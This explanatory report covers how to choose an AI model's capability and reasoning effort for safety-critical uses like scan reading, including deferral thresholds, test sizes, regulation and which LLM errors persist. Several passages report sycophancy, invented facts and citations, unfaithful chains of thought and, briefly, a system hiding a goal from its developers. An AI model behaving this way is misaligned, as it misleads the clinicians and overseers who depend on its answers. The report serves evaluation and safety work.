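# Choosing How Capable an AI System Should Be for Safety-Critical Decisions

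## The model and its reasoning effort as two separate choices

Hospitals, utilities and vehicle makers use artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions where an error can injure people or cause heavy loss. Whoever deploys such a system has to choose both a model and its reasoning effort. Models differ in capability, which is how hard a task they can complete at their best, as measured by tests. Reasoning effort is the setting that controls how much intermediate work a model writes out before it answers. Both capability and reasoning effort come in graded steps, and the higher steps usually cost more, but the most expensive combination is not necessarily the safest.

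A decision is safety-critical because of the consequences of getting it wrong, not because it is difficult. A program that reads chest scans does safety-critical work if a missed tumour would leave a patient untreated, but not if it is only sorting old scans for an archive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line and causes an outage because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. In driving, a misjudgment at speed can kill, and nobody has time to review the decision first.

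### Language models, tokens and chains of thought

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes which token, often a short word or a piece of a longer one, is likely to come next. It adds a token to the text, then repeats the process with the longer text. Developers build a model by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers until the program predicts a huge body of text well, and then train it further on particular tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written for governments by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. A hospital therefore picks a finished model, and changing the effort setting does not change the model's internal numbers.

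A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. It can help because each new token depends on the text before it, so each written step becomes input to the next. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) represents the process as T, A = M(x, C), where a model M receives a prompt x and a context C and returns a reasoning text T and an answer A. At first, users obtained T by putting worked examples in the prompt or by adding the phrase "Let's think step by step".

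A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning steps by default. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a simple program can check, and whatever led to correct answers is strengthened. Wang and colleagues find no obvious difference in structure between most reasoning models and the chat models they were built from.

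The user sets reasoning effort after all of this, separately for each request. OpenAI's developer guide lists seven levels, from none to max, although some models support only a few of them. One problem may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which the user pays for but does not see. If reasoning uses up the user's limit on response length, the response can come back incomplete, with no visible answer. In a control room, that is a failure however good the reasoning was. OpenAI advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens.

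According to Anthropic's *Effort*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, the reasoning effort setting affects every token in a response, including the model's calls to outside tools. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and fast model, the guide warns that in long agent tasks the lowest level makes the model more likely to skip a search, stop early or leave out a check. Tests should therefore cover one model at one reasoning effort, together with its tools and its rule for passing cases to a human.

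### One question at low and high effort

Wang and colleagues illustrate chain of thought with a small puzzle. A juggler has 16 balls, half of them are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. The task is to count the blue golf balls. In their example, the output without intermediate steps is just 4. With steps, the model writes that there are 16 / 2 = 8 golf balls, of which 8 / 2 = 4 are blue, and then answers 4.

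An effort setting adjusts how much reasoning a model does before answering. At low effort, the model might write those two divisions and stop. At high effort, it might also reach the answer by another route (a quarter of 16), consider whether "half" could refer to all the balls, reject that reading, and then give the same 4. The longer version costs more and takes more time, and on this question it gains nothing. The extra checks would help if the first reading were wrong, but they also give the model more chances to abandon a right answer, which is a measurable effect. Anthropic notes that the highest setting of Claude Opus 5 can bring gains on the most demanding tasks but is "prone to overthinking" on simpler ones. Overthinking means reasoning past the point of benefit, so that answers get worse or cost rises for nothing.

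The gain can vanish on hard questions too. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) compares effort levels on GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest current model. On a set of difficult medical questions, Luna wrote 331 tokens per question at low effort and got 53.4% right. At high effort it wrote 924 tokens, nearly three times as many, and got 53.0% right. The difference between effort levels varied across tests, so this result doesn't show how effort affects accuracy in general, even for Luna.

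### Why a result about one choice may not hold for the other

Training determines what information and skills a model has, while reasoning effort determines how long it works on a particular problem. If training didn't cover a rare drug interaction, a longer chain of thought is unlikely to supply it, unless the model uses the extra effort to look it up. More effort can help with a long calculation, where the model may have all the information and skills it needs and make mistakes only because it works through the steps too quickly.

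Some measurements vary one choice while holding the other fixed. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports results for two OpenAI models that had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 got 64% of a set of graduate-level science questions right, and the newer GPT-6 Astra got 89%. On competition mathematics, they scored 39% and 77%. The conditions differed slightly, since Astra received a different instruction and had one try per question while GPT-5.5 had eight. The gaps of 25 and 38 points are too wide for these differences to explain easily, so the newer model is better even without written reasoning.

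The pattern looks different when one model is run at several effort levels. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, scored GPT-6 Astra on its Intelligence Index at all five of the model's levels.

| Reasoning effort | Index score | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| low | 43 | 3.1 |
| medium | 52 | 6.6 |
| high | 55 | 8.0 |
| xhigh | 55 | 9.4 |
| max | 57 | 19.2 |

Going from low to medium effort adds nine points and takes three and a half minutes longer. Going from high to max adds two points and takes another eleven minutes. Because the index averages over many sorts of task, a deployer cannot tell from it whether the last two points fall on the cases that matter. Anthropic's guidance for Claude Fable 5.2 describes a similar pattern, with most of the gain reached by high effort and uneven gains above it. Anthropic also reports that its earlier Claude Fable 5 at lower settings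 often outperformed previous models at xhigh, which suggests that moving to a better model can improve results more than raising effort by several levels.

How much effort helps also depends on the model. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examined models that grade proofs. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from about 2,400 reasoning tokens to about 10,400, its agreement with the reference grades on which proofs should pass stayed at 0.84, while the cost of 200 gradings rose from $7.07 to $28.61. On a different sample, the agreement of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 0.72 at minimal effort to 0.84 at xhigh. Testing only one of these models would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other. Ten of Gemini's verdicts also changed with the longer reasoning, but the changes canceled out in the score. If each verdict were a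 decision about a patient, some patients would have received a worse decision even though the score stayed the same.

An effort setting does not fix the amount of reasoning a model does. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". It advises developers to rerun their own tests across effort levels when they change models, because the same level can produce a different amount of thinking, as it does in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and its predecessor. The default level can also change. Earlier Opus models default to high and Opus 5.5 defaults to medium, so an operator who upgrades without choosing a level gets a stronger model working one level lower. Requesting a length in the prompt is no more reliable, at least with small models. In an experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the open model Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on school mathematics problems when prompted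 to use 256, and 735 when prompted to use 1,024, while its accuracy stayed flat.

The choice of model and the choice of reasoning effort are not completely separate. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews a dispute over what reinforcement learning adds to a model. Some researchers found that a base model without this training catches up with the reasoning model made from it if it gets enough attempts at a problem, which suggests that the training only made existing ability easier to reach. Others found that reasoning models produced solutions that were absent from the base model. Either way, a reasoning model's published score depends on both its training and the effort level at which testers ran it, so the score is hard to use without knowing that level.

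### Two expectations about greater ability

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that making AI systems more capable would reduce their mistakes. They define a mistake as an output that leads to harm the developer did not intend, when the system "did not know" that it would. They count the system as knowing if anything in the model or its training could in principle have been used to predict the harm. Since they attribute mistakes to "a lack of capabilities or information", they say a major part of the remedy "is simply to make AI systems more capable".

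When a case needs greater assurance, operators can add other measures. They can keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes altogether, as the leaders of the United States and China have affirmed for the decision to use nuclear weapons. They can add a shield, a separate check that verifies each action before it takes effect, as in one AI system for cooling data centres. They can also deploy in stages, raising the stakes only as they find and fix faults, as developers have done with self-driving cars.

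The argument is sensible but narrower than it may seem. Shah and colleagues consider only severe harm, defined as harm large enough to damage humanity significantly. They judge that mistakes are unlikely to cause it and set the subject aside. A missed tumour falls far below that bar, so their reassurance does not extend to a radiology department. Greater capability also does not supply missing information. In their own example, hospital staff pass on key facts by word of mouth, while the AI system sees only the digital record. A more capable model reading the same record would still lack those facts. They also warn that splitting a problem into deeply nested parts can lose the priorities that should govern the whole, and they compare this to the Challenger disaster, in which senior managers did not take low-level concerns seriously enough. This risk comes from one way of organising long reasoning,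 and greater capability does not obviously remove it.

Greater ability may instead bring failures of its own. Wang and colleagues, who reviewed work up to June 2025, concluded that leading reasoning models often have "comparable or even greater vulnerabilities" in safety, robustness and privacy. In several of the studies they cover, reasoning models invented facts more often than models without reasoning training, and had more trouble recognising that a question had no answer. They add that a reasoning model's false statements are often orderly and persuasive, which makes them harder for readers to catch. Hu and colleagues list similar side effects, including chains of thought that do not match the computation behind the answer. The studies they review conflict on invented facts, though. One found that a complete training process reduced the problem, while another found that reinforcement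 learning often still made it worse. Most of this evidence comes from models of 2025 or earlier.

More reasoning effort can cause the same kind of trouble even when the model stays the same. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) tested models on some questions that lacked the information needed to settle them, where the right response was to recognise this. Models did so on 77.1% of trials when they answered directly, and the share fell with each longer reasoning condition, to 62.1% at the longest. The same instructions made almost no difference on control questions that did have an answer, so a deployer who tested only answerable questions would have missed the decline.

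The two expectations can both be true, and Shah and colleagues help explain why. They treat sycophancy, or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy, as misalignment rather than a mistake. They also consider improving capability one of the conditions necessary for the gravest form of misalignment, in which a system deliberately hides a goal its developers would reject. On their account, a stronger model could therefore make fewer mistakes and still be more dangerous in another respect. An overall error rate would not reveal this, so the test has to count each kind of failure separately, at more than one level of capability and effort. Other versions of the second expectation hold that smarter systems behave less coherently, and some who share the worry favour deliberately limiting capability.

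These weaknesses occur in systems that are strong in other areas. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that mathematicians using AI had already solved hundreds of long-standing open problems since September. Such ability may still be uneven. The *International AI Safety Report*, with evidence up to December 2025, described systems that answered expert-level science questions yet had trouble counting the objects in an image, though models have improved a good deal since. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician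 just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that the kind of intelligence behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Errors are also unusually easy to catch in a proof like this, because a computer can check every line before anyone relies on the result, and no such checker exists for a scan or a busy junction.

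## Stating what the decision needs before choosing a system

Before a hospital looks at any model for reading chest scans, it has to estimate how much harm a wrong reading does and decide how often it can accept one. Without those figures, it can only compare test scores, which usually count every error alike. One example is a system that detects pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. A severe case can kill quickly if untreated. The costs and accuracy figures for this system are illustrative unless a named source supplies them.

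### Putting a cost on each outcome

For each scan, the system can give the right answer, give a wrong one, or defer by passing the scan to a radiologist. A right answer has a penalty of 0 and a deferral has a penalty of 1. The penalty for an error is the largest number of deferrals the hospital would accept to avoid it. If the hospital would have a radiologist read up to 50 extra scans to prevent one error, the penalty is 50. This avoids putting a monetary value on a patient's health, but choosing the number is still uncomfortable, and clinicians are better placed to do it than the software's supplier.

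A deferral takes a radiologist's time, makes the patient wait, and can still end in a misread scan. Suppose the time and delay together count as a loss of 0.5, an error counts as a loss of 50, and radiologists misread 1% of scans. Misreadings then add an average loss of 0.5 per deferral, for a total of 1. At night, when one radiologist covers the whole hospital, the total might be 5. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for this variation by writing the loss from a deferral as c(x), which can differ for each case x.

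Reasoning effort also affects the harms to weigh. A model may reach its length limit before it answers and return a blank. If someone notices the blank and reads the scan, the result is an unplanned deferral, but if nobody does, it may be a missed collapse. Slow answers can also harm a patient who is struggling to breathe, and GPT-6 Astra takes 16 minutes longer per task at its highest effort than at its lowest.

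How much harm a mistake does depends on the system's job. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a chapter from a professional society for regulatory specialists, explains that triage software helps clinicians find and prioritise urgent patients. If triage software misses a collapsed lung, the scan stays in the ordinary queue and a radiologist reads it later. If a system that clears scans on its own makes the same mistake, the patient may go home untreated. A hospital therefore needs to list the consequences of mistakes separately for each use, even when the software is identical.

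This method assumes that someone can list the outcomes and estimate how likely they are. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) describes problems where that fails, such as large policy decisions with too many interacting possibilities to work through and some uncertainties that nobody can resolve. Putting numbers on such a decision gives a precise result with little evidence to support it. The method is much better suited to reading scans for a collapsed lung, because there are few possible answers and the hospital can often find out later which patients had one.

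### The deferral rule

Let p be the probability that the system's answer is right, E the cost of an error and D the cost of a deferral. If the system answers, it pays nothing with probability p and E with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost, meaning the average over many such cases, is (1 − p)E. If it defers, it pays D. Answering is cheaper when (1 − p)E < D, which rearranges to:

p > 1 − D/E

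If a deferral has weight D = 1 and an error has weight E = 50, the system should answer only when it is more than 98% likely to be right. At night, when D is 5, the threshold drops to 90%. The radiologist's accuracy also limits the threshold. If D includes a 1% chance of human error, raising E also raises D, so the threshold approaches 99% instead of 100%. With a higher threshold, the hospital would send the radiologist some scans that the system is more likely to read correctly.

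Researchers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who published on it in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for a yes-or-no question, with c standing for D/E. The system should answer yes if the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answer no if it is below c, and defer in between. The range for deferral disappears once c reaches one half, because the likelier answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right. Deferring is therefore never better when an error is less than twice as bad as a deferral.

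Chow also showed that as a deployer lowers the threshold c, deferrals rise and errors fall, with diminishing returns. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) notes that the slope of this trade-off at any point equals c. With c at 0.02, the hospital should keep deferring its least certain scans as long as 100 more deferrals would prevent at least two errors.

The rule's weak point is p. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that the rule is optimal only if the probabilities are known exactly, which is impossible in practice, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* adds that they are especially hard to estimate with deep neural networks, the type of program behind language models. This objection is right, but it matters less than it seems because, as the 2020 paper on cost-sensitive classification explains, the system only needs to know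 which side of the threshold a case falls on. If c is 0.2, probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision, because both are above 80%.

A threshold of 98% leaves much less room for error in a model's confidence. Suppose a model is overconfident, and its answers marked 99% are right only 90% of the time. Under the rule, the model still gives those answers, and each one costs 5 on average, five times as much as a deferral. Researchers still judge other methods against this rule, and *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) proves that a newer family of methods can match it at any deferral cost. A deployer has to run separate tests to check whether a particular model's confidence is good enough to use in the rule.

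Giving every error the same penalty is also a simplification. Missing a collapsed lung can be fatal, while a false alarm may lead to a second look or an unnecessary procedure. Suppose the penalty is 100 for a miss, 5 for a false alarm and 1 for deferring to a radiologist, and let q be the probability that the lung has collapsed. Clearing the scan has an average penalty of 100q, so it is better than deferring only when q is below 1%. Raising the alarm has an average penalty of 5(1 − q), so it is better than deferring only when q is above 80%. The system should defer when q is between 1% and 80%. A system with one confidence threshold for both answers would clear too many scans or defer too many that should raise an alarm.

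### Two systems and a radiologist

This example goes back to the simpler weighting, in which every error counts the same. System A answers every scan and is right on 90% and wrong on 10%. System B is right on 84%, wrong on 4% and defers on the other 12%. A is right on more scans, so a ranking by accuracy would put it first.

If an error costs 50 and a deferral costs 1, A's 10 errors per 100 scans cost 500, while B's 4 errors and 12 deferrals cost 212. B makes six fewer errors than A but defers 12 scans, so it is better whenever an error costs more than two deferrals. A third option is to send every scan to a radiologist. The table shows the cost of each option per 100 scans, with a deferral always costing 1.

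| Option | Error costs 1 | Error costs 5 | Error costs 20 | Error costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 | 50 | 200 | 500 |
| System B | 16 | 32 | 92 | 212 |
| Radiologist reads all | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

System A has the lowest cost when an error costs less than 2, and system B does when an error costs between 2 and 22. Above 22, the hospital does better without either system. The hospital puts the cost of an error at 50, and at that figure B costs much less than A but more than twice as much as the radiologist.

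B answered 88 scans and got 84 right, or 95.5%, so either its threshold is too low or it is overconfident. If it had answered only when it was at least 98% likely to be right, at least 98% of its answers should have been right on average. The hospital gains from letting a system answer only if the error rate among the answered scans is below D/E, here 2%. A version of B that deferred 40 scans and made one error on the other 60 would cost 90, slightly less than the radiologist alone. The hospital can take the 2% limit to a supplier as a requirement, which an accuracy score would not have provided.

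The comparison is valid only if each deferral has the same weight however many there are. If 40 deferrals per 100 scans would overload the radiology department, each one should have a weight above 1, and the hospital should redo the calculation with the higher weight.

### How many test cases a low error rate needs

A requirement is useful only if a test can show that a system meets it. Suppose a system makes no errors at all on n test cases. Its true error rate, r, could still be above zero, because the test may have happened to miss the cases it gets wrong. If the cases are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − r)^n. The usual practice is to look for the error rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

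(1 − r)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate r is about 3/n. A hundred cases without an error show only that the rate is probably below 3%, and it takes about 3,000 to show a rate below 0.1%. With one error, the bound is about 4.7/n, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes more than 4,700 cases.

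The error rate among answers has to be below D/E, so a test with no errors needs about 3 × E/D answered cases to show this. If an error is as bad as 50 deferrals, 150 answered cases are enough. If it is as bad as 1,000 deferrals, the hospital needs 3,000. Deferred scans don't count towards these totals, so a system that defers 40% of scans must process 250 to produce 150 answers.

The arithmetic fails if the cases are not independent. Ten scans of one patient provide less evidence than one scan from each of ten patients, and running the system on the same scan ten times measures only its consistency. If all 3,000 scans come from one hospital with one make of scanner, the bound applies only to that hospital and make of scanner.

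Testing many settings makes it more likely that one will look better than it is by chance. Suppose a deployer tests three models at five effort levels each, and all 15 combinations have a true error rate of exactly 0.1%. Each has a 5% chance of making no errors in 3,000 cases. If the runs were independent, there would be a 54% chance that at least one of the 15 made no errors, and the deployer would naturally pick that one. The deployer can avoid being misled by choosing a setting on one set of cases and then testing it on new ones.

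Real test sets are often smaller than these figures require. BriefCase, a triage product for collapsed lungs, went through US clearance with a test on 619 chest X-rays, 139 of which showed a collapse. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* reports that the software caught 94.2% of the collapses, with a 95% confidence interval from 89.9% to 97.8%, and correctly did not flag 90.8% of the scans without a collapse. Its true miss rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. Even if it had caught all 139 collapses, the test could not have ruled out a miss rate of about 2%. That may be acceptable for software that moves scans up a queue, but it would be weak evidence for software that sends patients home.

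### Why rare and severe cases need their own sample

Suppose one chest scan in 100 shows a collapsed lung. A program that always answered "no collapse" would be right on 99% of scans but miss every collapse. A random sample of 3,000 scans would contain about 30 collapses, and even if the system caught all 30, the upper bound on its miss rate would still be about 10%. To show a miss rate below 1%, the hospital needs about 300 scans with collapses, which means either a random sample of about 30,000 scans or a sample deliberately chosen to include more collapses.

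The same applies to groups within the collapses. The largest collapses are the most urgent, and small ones on a poor-quality bedside image may be the hardest to see. If either group makes up a tenth of the sample, 300 collapses include only 30 from that group, and its bound is back to 10%. A system can therefore pass the overall test and still fail often on the patients who would suffer most from a mistake. The hospital has to decide in advance which groups are serious enough to need their own bound, and collect enough cases of each.

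The overall score on an enriched sample doesn't describe performance in ordinary work. Of the X-rays in the BriefCase test, 22% showed a collapse, and about three alerts in four were correct. If only one X-ray in 100 showed a collapse, the same detection rates applied to 10,000 scans would find 94 of the 100 collapses, miss 6 and raise about 900 false alarms, so roughly nine alerts in ten would be false. The solution is to measure the error rate separately in each group, then weight each rate by how often that group occurs at the hospital and how serious its errors are.

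### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties, short of a ban, to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices, and AI in a list of sensitive uses that includes critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life, but gives no figure. Providers must declare in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured it. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the article suggests backup or fail-safe plans for this.

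The European Commission's *Article 9*, on risk management, is the part of the Act closest to the calculation above. It requires providers to test a system before it goes on sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose, and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The text does not specify whose judgment counts as sound or what ratio of harm to benefit is acceptable. A provider that had written down how harmful a miss would be, the resulting error limit and the number of test cases behind it could answer both questions much better than one that had picked a round number.

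Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Automation bias matters for the deferral calculations because they assume that a radiologist looks at a deferred scan properly. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the provision for concentrating on providers, when the system's design and the setting in which people use it also cause the bias. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in the robustness rules.

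None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) places medical devices in the later group and stresses that the dates are fixed, so companies should not count on another delay. The duties were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared by then, and the others were still in development. For now, a scan-reading company has no official EU standard that gives a number for "appropriate."

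The duties could also change for particular products. Where existing product law gives equal or better protection, the Commission can limit the Act's overlapping requirements, and it has until August 2, 2027 to specify where. For civil aviation, the Commission instead has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. A system on sale before the relevant date generally stays outside the high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly. Replacing the underlying model looks like such a change. Raising the model's reasoning effort is harder to classify, even though it can change which patients get a wrong answer.

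American rules are more specific about evidence for this kind of product. The federal regulation for radiology triage software, reproduced in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, calls for diagnostic accuracy with a measure of statistical uncertainty, such as confidence intervals. It also calls for separate results by factors such as disease stage, lesion characteristics and imaging equipment. A hospital needs these breakdowns to spot a weakness in a rare group, but the passage sets no minimum number of cases for each.

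Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is less settled. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which covers AI devices from design to maintenance, was still a non-binding draft in July 2026. The FDA has finalised a narrower document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which covers changes that the maker of an AI device plans and describes in advance. A company that expects to move to a newer model or a different effort level has reason to write such a plan, and the tests the new version must pass, before the change becomes urgent.

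## Which errors shrink in more capable models and which remain

Buying the newest or largest model usually helps a hospital meet the error limit it has set. Newer models make far fewer mistakes on tasks where somebody can check the answer, and many weaknesses that researchers described between 2022 and 2025 have almost disappeared. But some kinds of error have hardly changed and a few have become more common, and a model's general ranking is a poor guide to which ones it still makes.

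### Early evidence that larger models could do worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that researchers launched in 2022 to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. One task asked the model to finish a famous saying with an unexpected word. Larger models were more likely to write the familiar ending, which they had memorised better. Another gave examples of bets in which the sensible choice happened to win, then asked whether a sensible bet that lost had been a good decision. Larger models were more likely to judge the bet by its result.

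Most of these declines held only over a certain range of sizes. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2023), Wei and colleagues gave the same tasks to models trained with up to five times as much computation as the earlier ones. On six of the 11 tasks, scores fell and then rose again as models grew, and only four kept getting worse. A mid-sized model may be able to pick up the misleading pattern but not to solve the real task. Some researchers have since found a similar decline when they lengthen a model's reasoning.

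*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024) compared earlier and later models from three families, including OpenAI's models up to GPT-4, on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography. The later models were right more often, but they tended to give plausible wrong answers to hard questions, which the earlier models had often avoided. People who checked the answers often missed the mistakes. The researchers found no level of difficulty, however low, at which the models were fully dependable. Those models are long out of date, but both problems still exist in some form. Leading models differ widely in how often they guess instead of declining to answer, and some still fail easy questions.

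A 2025 study also found that newer models did worse. According to *AI si o vědě vymýšlí jako bulvár, varuje studie*, a report by the Czech public broadcaster ČT24, Uwe Peters and colleagues collected 4,900 summaries of scientific articles from ten language models. A typical error turned a statement that a treatment was effective in one study into a general claim that it is effective. GPT-4o and DeepSeek, then among the newer models, did this more than older ones, and asking the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the number of sweeping conclusions. Developers have since replaced those models, so the result doesn't show that current models make this error, but it is a reason to test for it.

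### Fifty published findings on newer models

Queen and Zou (2026) ran a much broader check in *The shelf life of LLM findings*. They repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about large language models (LLMs) on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. The models ranged from small to large.

They expressed each result as a relative effect size, where 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper and 0 means it is gone. They then fitted a trend line of effect size against model release date and classified each finding by the line's value at September 30, 2026. A finding counts as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remains. The other labels mark effects that have shrunk less, stayed near their original strength or grown.

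| Verdict | Findings | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Mostly failures of skill, such as miscounting letters, getting arithmetic wrong in other number bases, missing facts in the middle of long texts and inventing citations |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Trouble with instructions spread over several messages, errors in niche subjects, invented names of software packages, some social biases |
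| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Judges favouring their own writing, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven choice of "random" numbers |

Some newer models invent far fewer citations than older ones did. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented a citation, though some other models still do. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises Nature's coverage of the study, cites Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who cautions that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including old ones.

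Findings also held for very different lengths of time. On average, a finding held for about 16 months after publication, according to UA.News, but the tendency to overcomplicate simple mathematics problems faded within about six weeks. The tendency to describe Black women as resilient disproportionately often lasted more than three years. A deployer therefore cannot assume that a weakness is gone just because the paper describing it is two years old.

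An "expired" finding can also describe an error that is still too common for safety-critical use. If a flaw once appeared in half of a model's answers and now appears in one in ten, a fifth of the original effect remains and the finding has expired, but a hospital with a 2% error limit could not accept that rate. The label also describes a trend across all the models, and Queen and Zou note that a finding can expire while the effect is still strong in individual models. A hospital that buys a small model to run on its own computers may be buying one of those. The 50 findings were also widely cited, which gave developers a strong reason to fix them, so obscure weaknesses may last longer.

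### Why errors of skill fade faster than biases in judgment

Errors of skill probably shrink because developers can train directly against them. A program can check whether a model counted letters correctly, which suits reinforcement learning, but no program can settle which of two decent reports deserves the higher mark. If the people who rate a model's answers like being praised, training may even strengthen its tendency to flatter.

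The pattern is a tendency, and the counts by topic do not show it clearly. Five of the nine findings about reasoning expired, but so did six of the eleven about sycophancy and deception, almost the same share. Three of the ten findings about models as judges and raters (30%) persisted or strengthened, compared with 11 of all 50 (22%). With groups this small, that difference could easily be chance.

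Some biases in judgment have faded, including position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears in a list. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found it strong in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and much weaker in leading models such as GPT-5.2. Reasoning models showed almost none. Unlike most biases, position bias is easy for anyone to expose, because reordering the options doesn't change the right answer. This suggests that whether an error shrinks depends more on how easily developers can detect and correct it than on whether it involves skill or judgment.

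AI judges' bias towards their own writing is harder to remove and matters more for safety. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability does not reduce this bias and can make it worse. If a hospital uses the same model, or two closely related ones, to draft a scan report and check it, the checker may miss errors because the text resembles its own writing. A more capable checker would not solve this, so the hospital should test the checker on drafts with known errors, written by several different models.

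Sycophancy has both shrunk and grown, because the term covers several behaviours. Queen and Zou list abandoning a correct answer when challenged as expired, and praise that follows the user's preference as strengthened. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) also tested sycophancy by asking 45 models to endorse one of two defensible options, such as a name for a cat, first neutrally and then with "right?" at the end. The added word raised agreement by 4 percentage points in early GPT models and lowered it by 28 in recent ones. In Claude models, the effect went from a rise of 7 points to a fall of 32.

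When Parikh replaced "right?" with "maybe?", agreement rose in all 45 models, by 19.6 points on average. Part of that rise may be reasonable, since "maybe" makes the claim weaker and easier to accept. Parikh also ran most models without reasoning, on questions with no wrong answer, so the size of the effect may not carry over to medicine. Still, a tired doctor is more likely to type "no collapse, maybe?" than to insist, and a test that only checks whether a model resists a confident user would miss errors of this kind. In Parikh's short scenes of social pressure, newer models gave in less often, 23% of the time against 43% for the oldest third.

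### Easy questions, answered every time

Ordinary test scores can hide unreliable performance on easy tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, try to measure the "reliability floor", meaning how consistently a system gets easy tasks right across repeats and close variants. Their test has 544 prompts in 20 categories. One prompt asks how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

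The prompts form 136 families of four close variants, and each model was scored in several ways. The usual score, pass@1, is the share of prompts a model gets right on one try. A more generous score, family pass@4, gives credit if the model succeeds at least once over repeated tries. The strict score, family pass^4, counts a family only if the model gets all four variants right on all four tries, which takes 16 correct answers out of 16.

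The top five of the 18 models got 96% to 98% on one try and 100% on the generous score. Their strict scores averaged 85.8% (80.5% to 92.4%), so they could solve every family but failed at least once in about one in seven. The gap between generous and strict scores was much larger for weaker models. The lowest strict score among 12 representative models was 18.6%, although that model solved nearly every family at least once.

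The strict score also indicates how the errors are distributed. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get all 16 answers right in about 61% of the families (0.97^16). The leading models did much better, so their errors cluster in certain families. This clustering helps a deployer because a fault that keeps appearing on one kind of question is easier to find in testing, and the system can pass that kind of question to a person. However, asking the model the same question again will often fail to catch such an error, because the second answer is likely to be wrong too.

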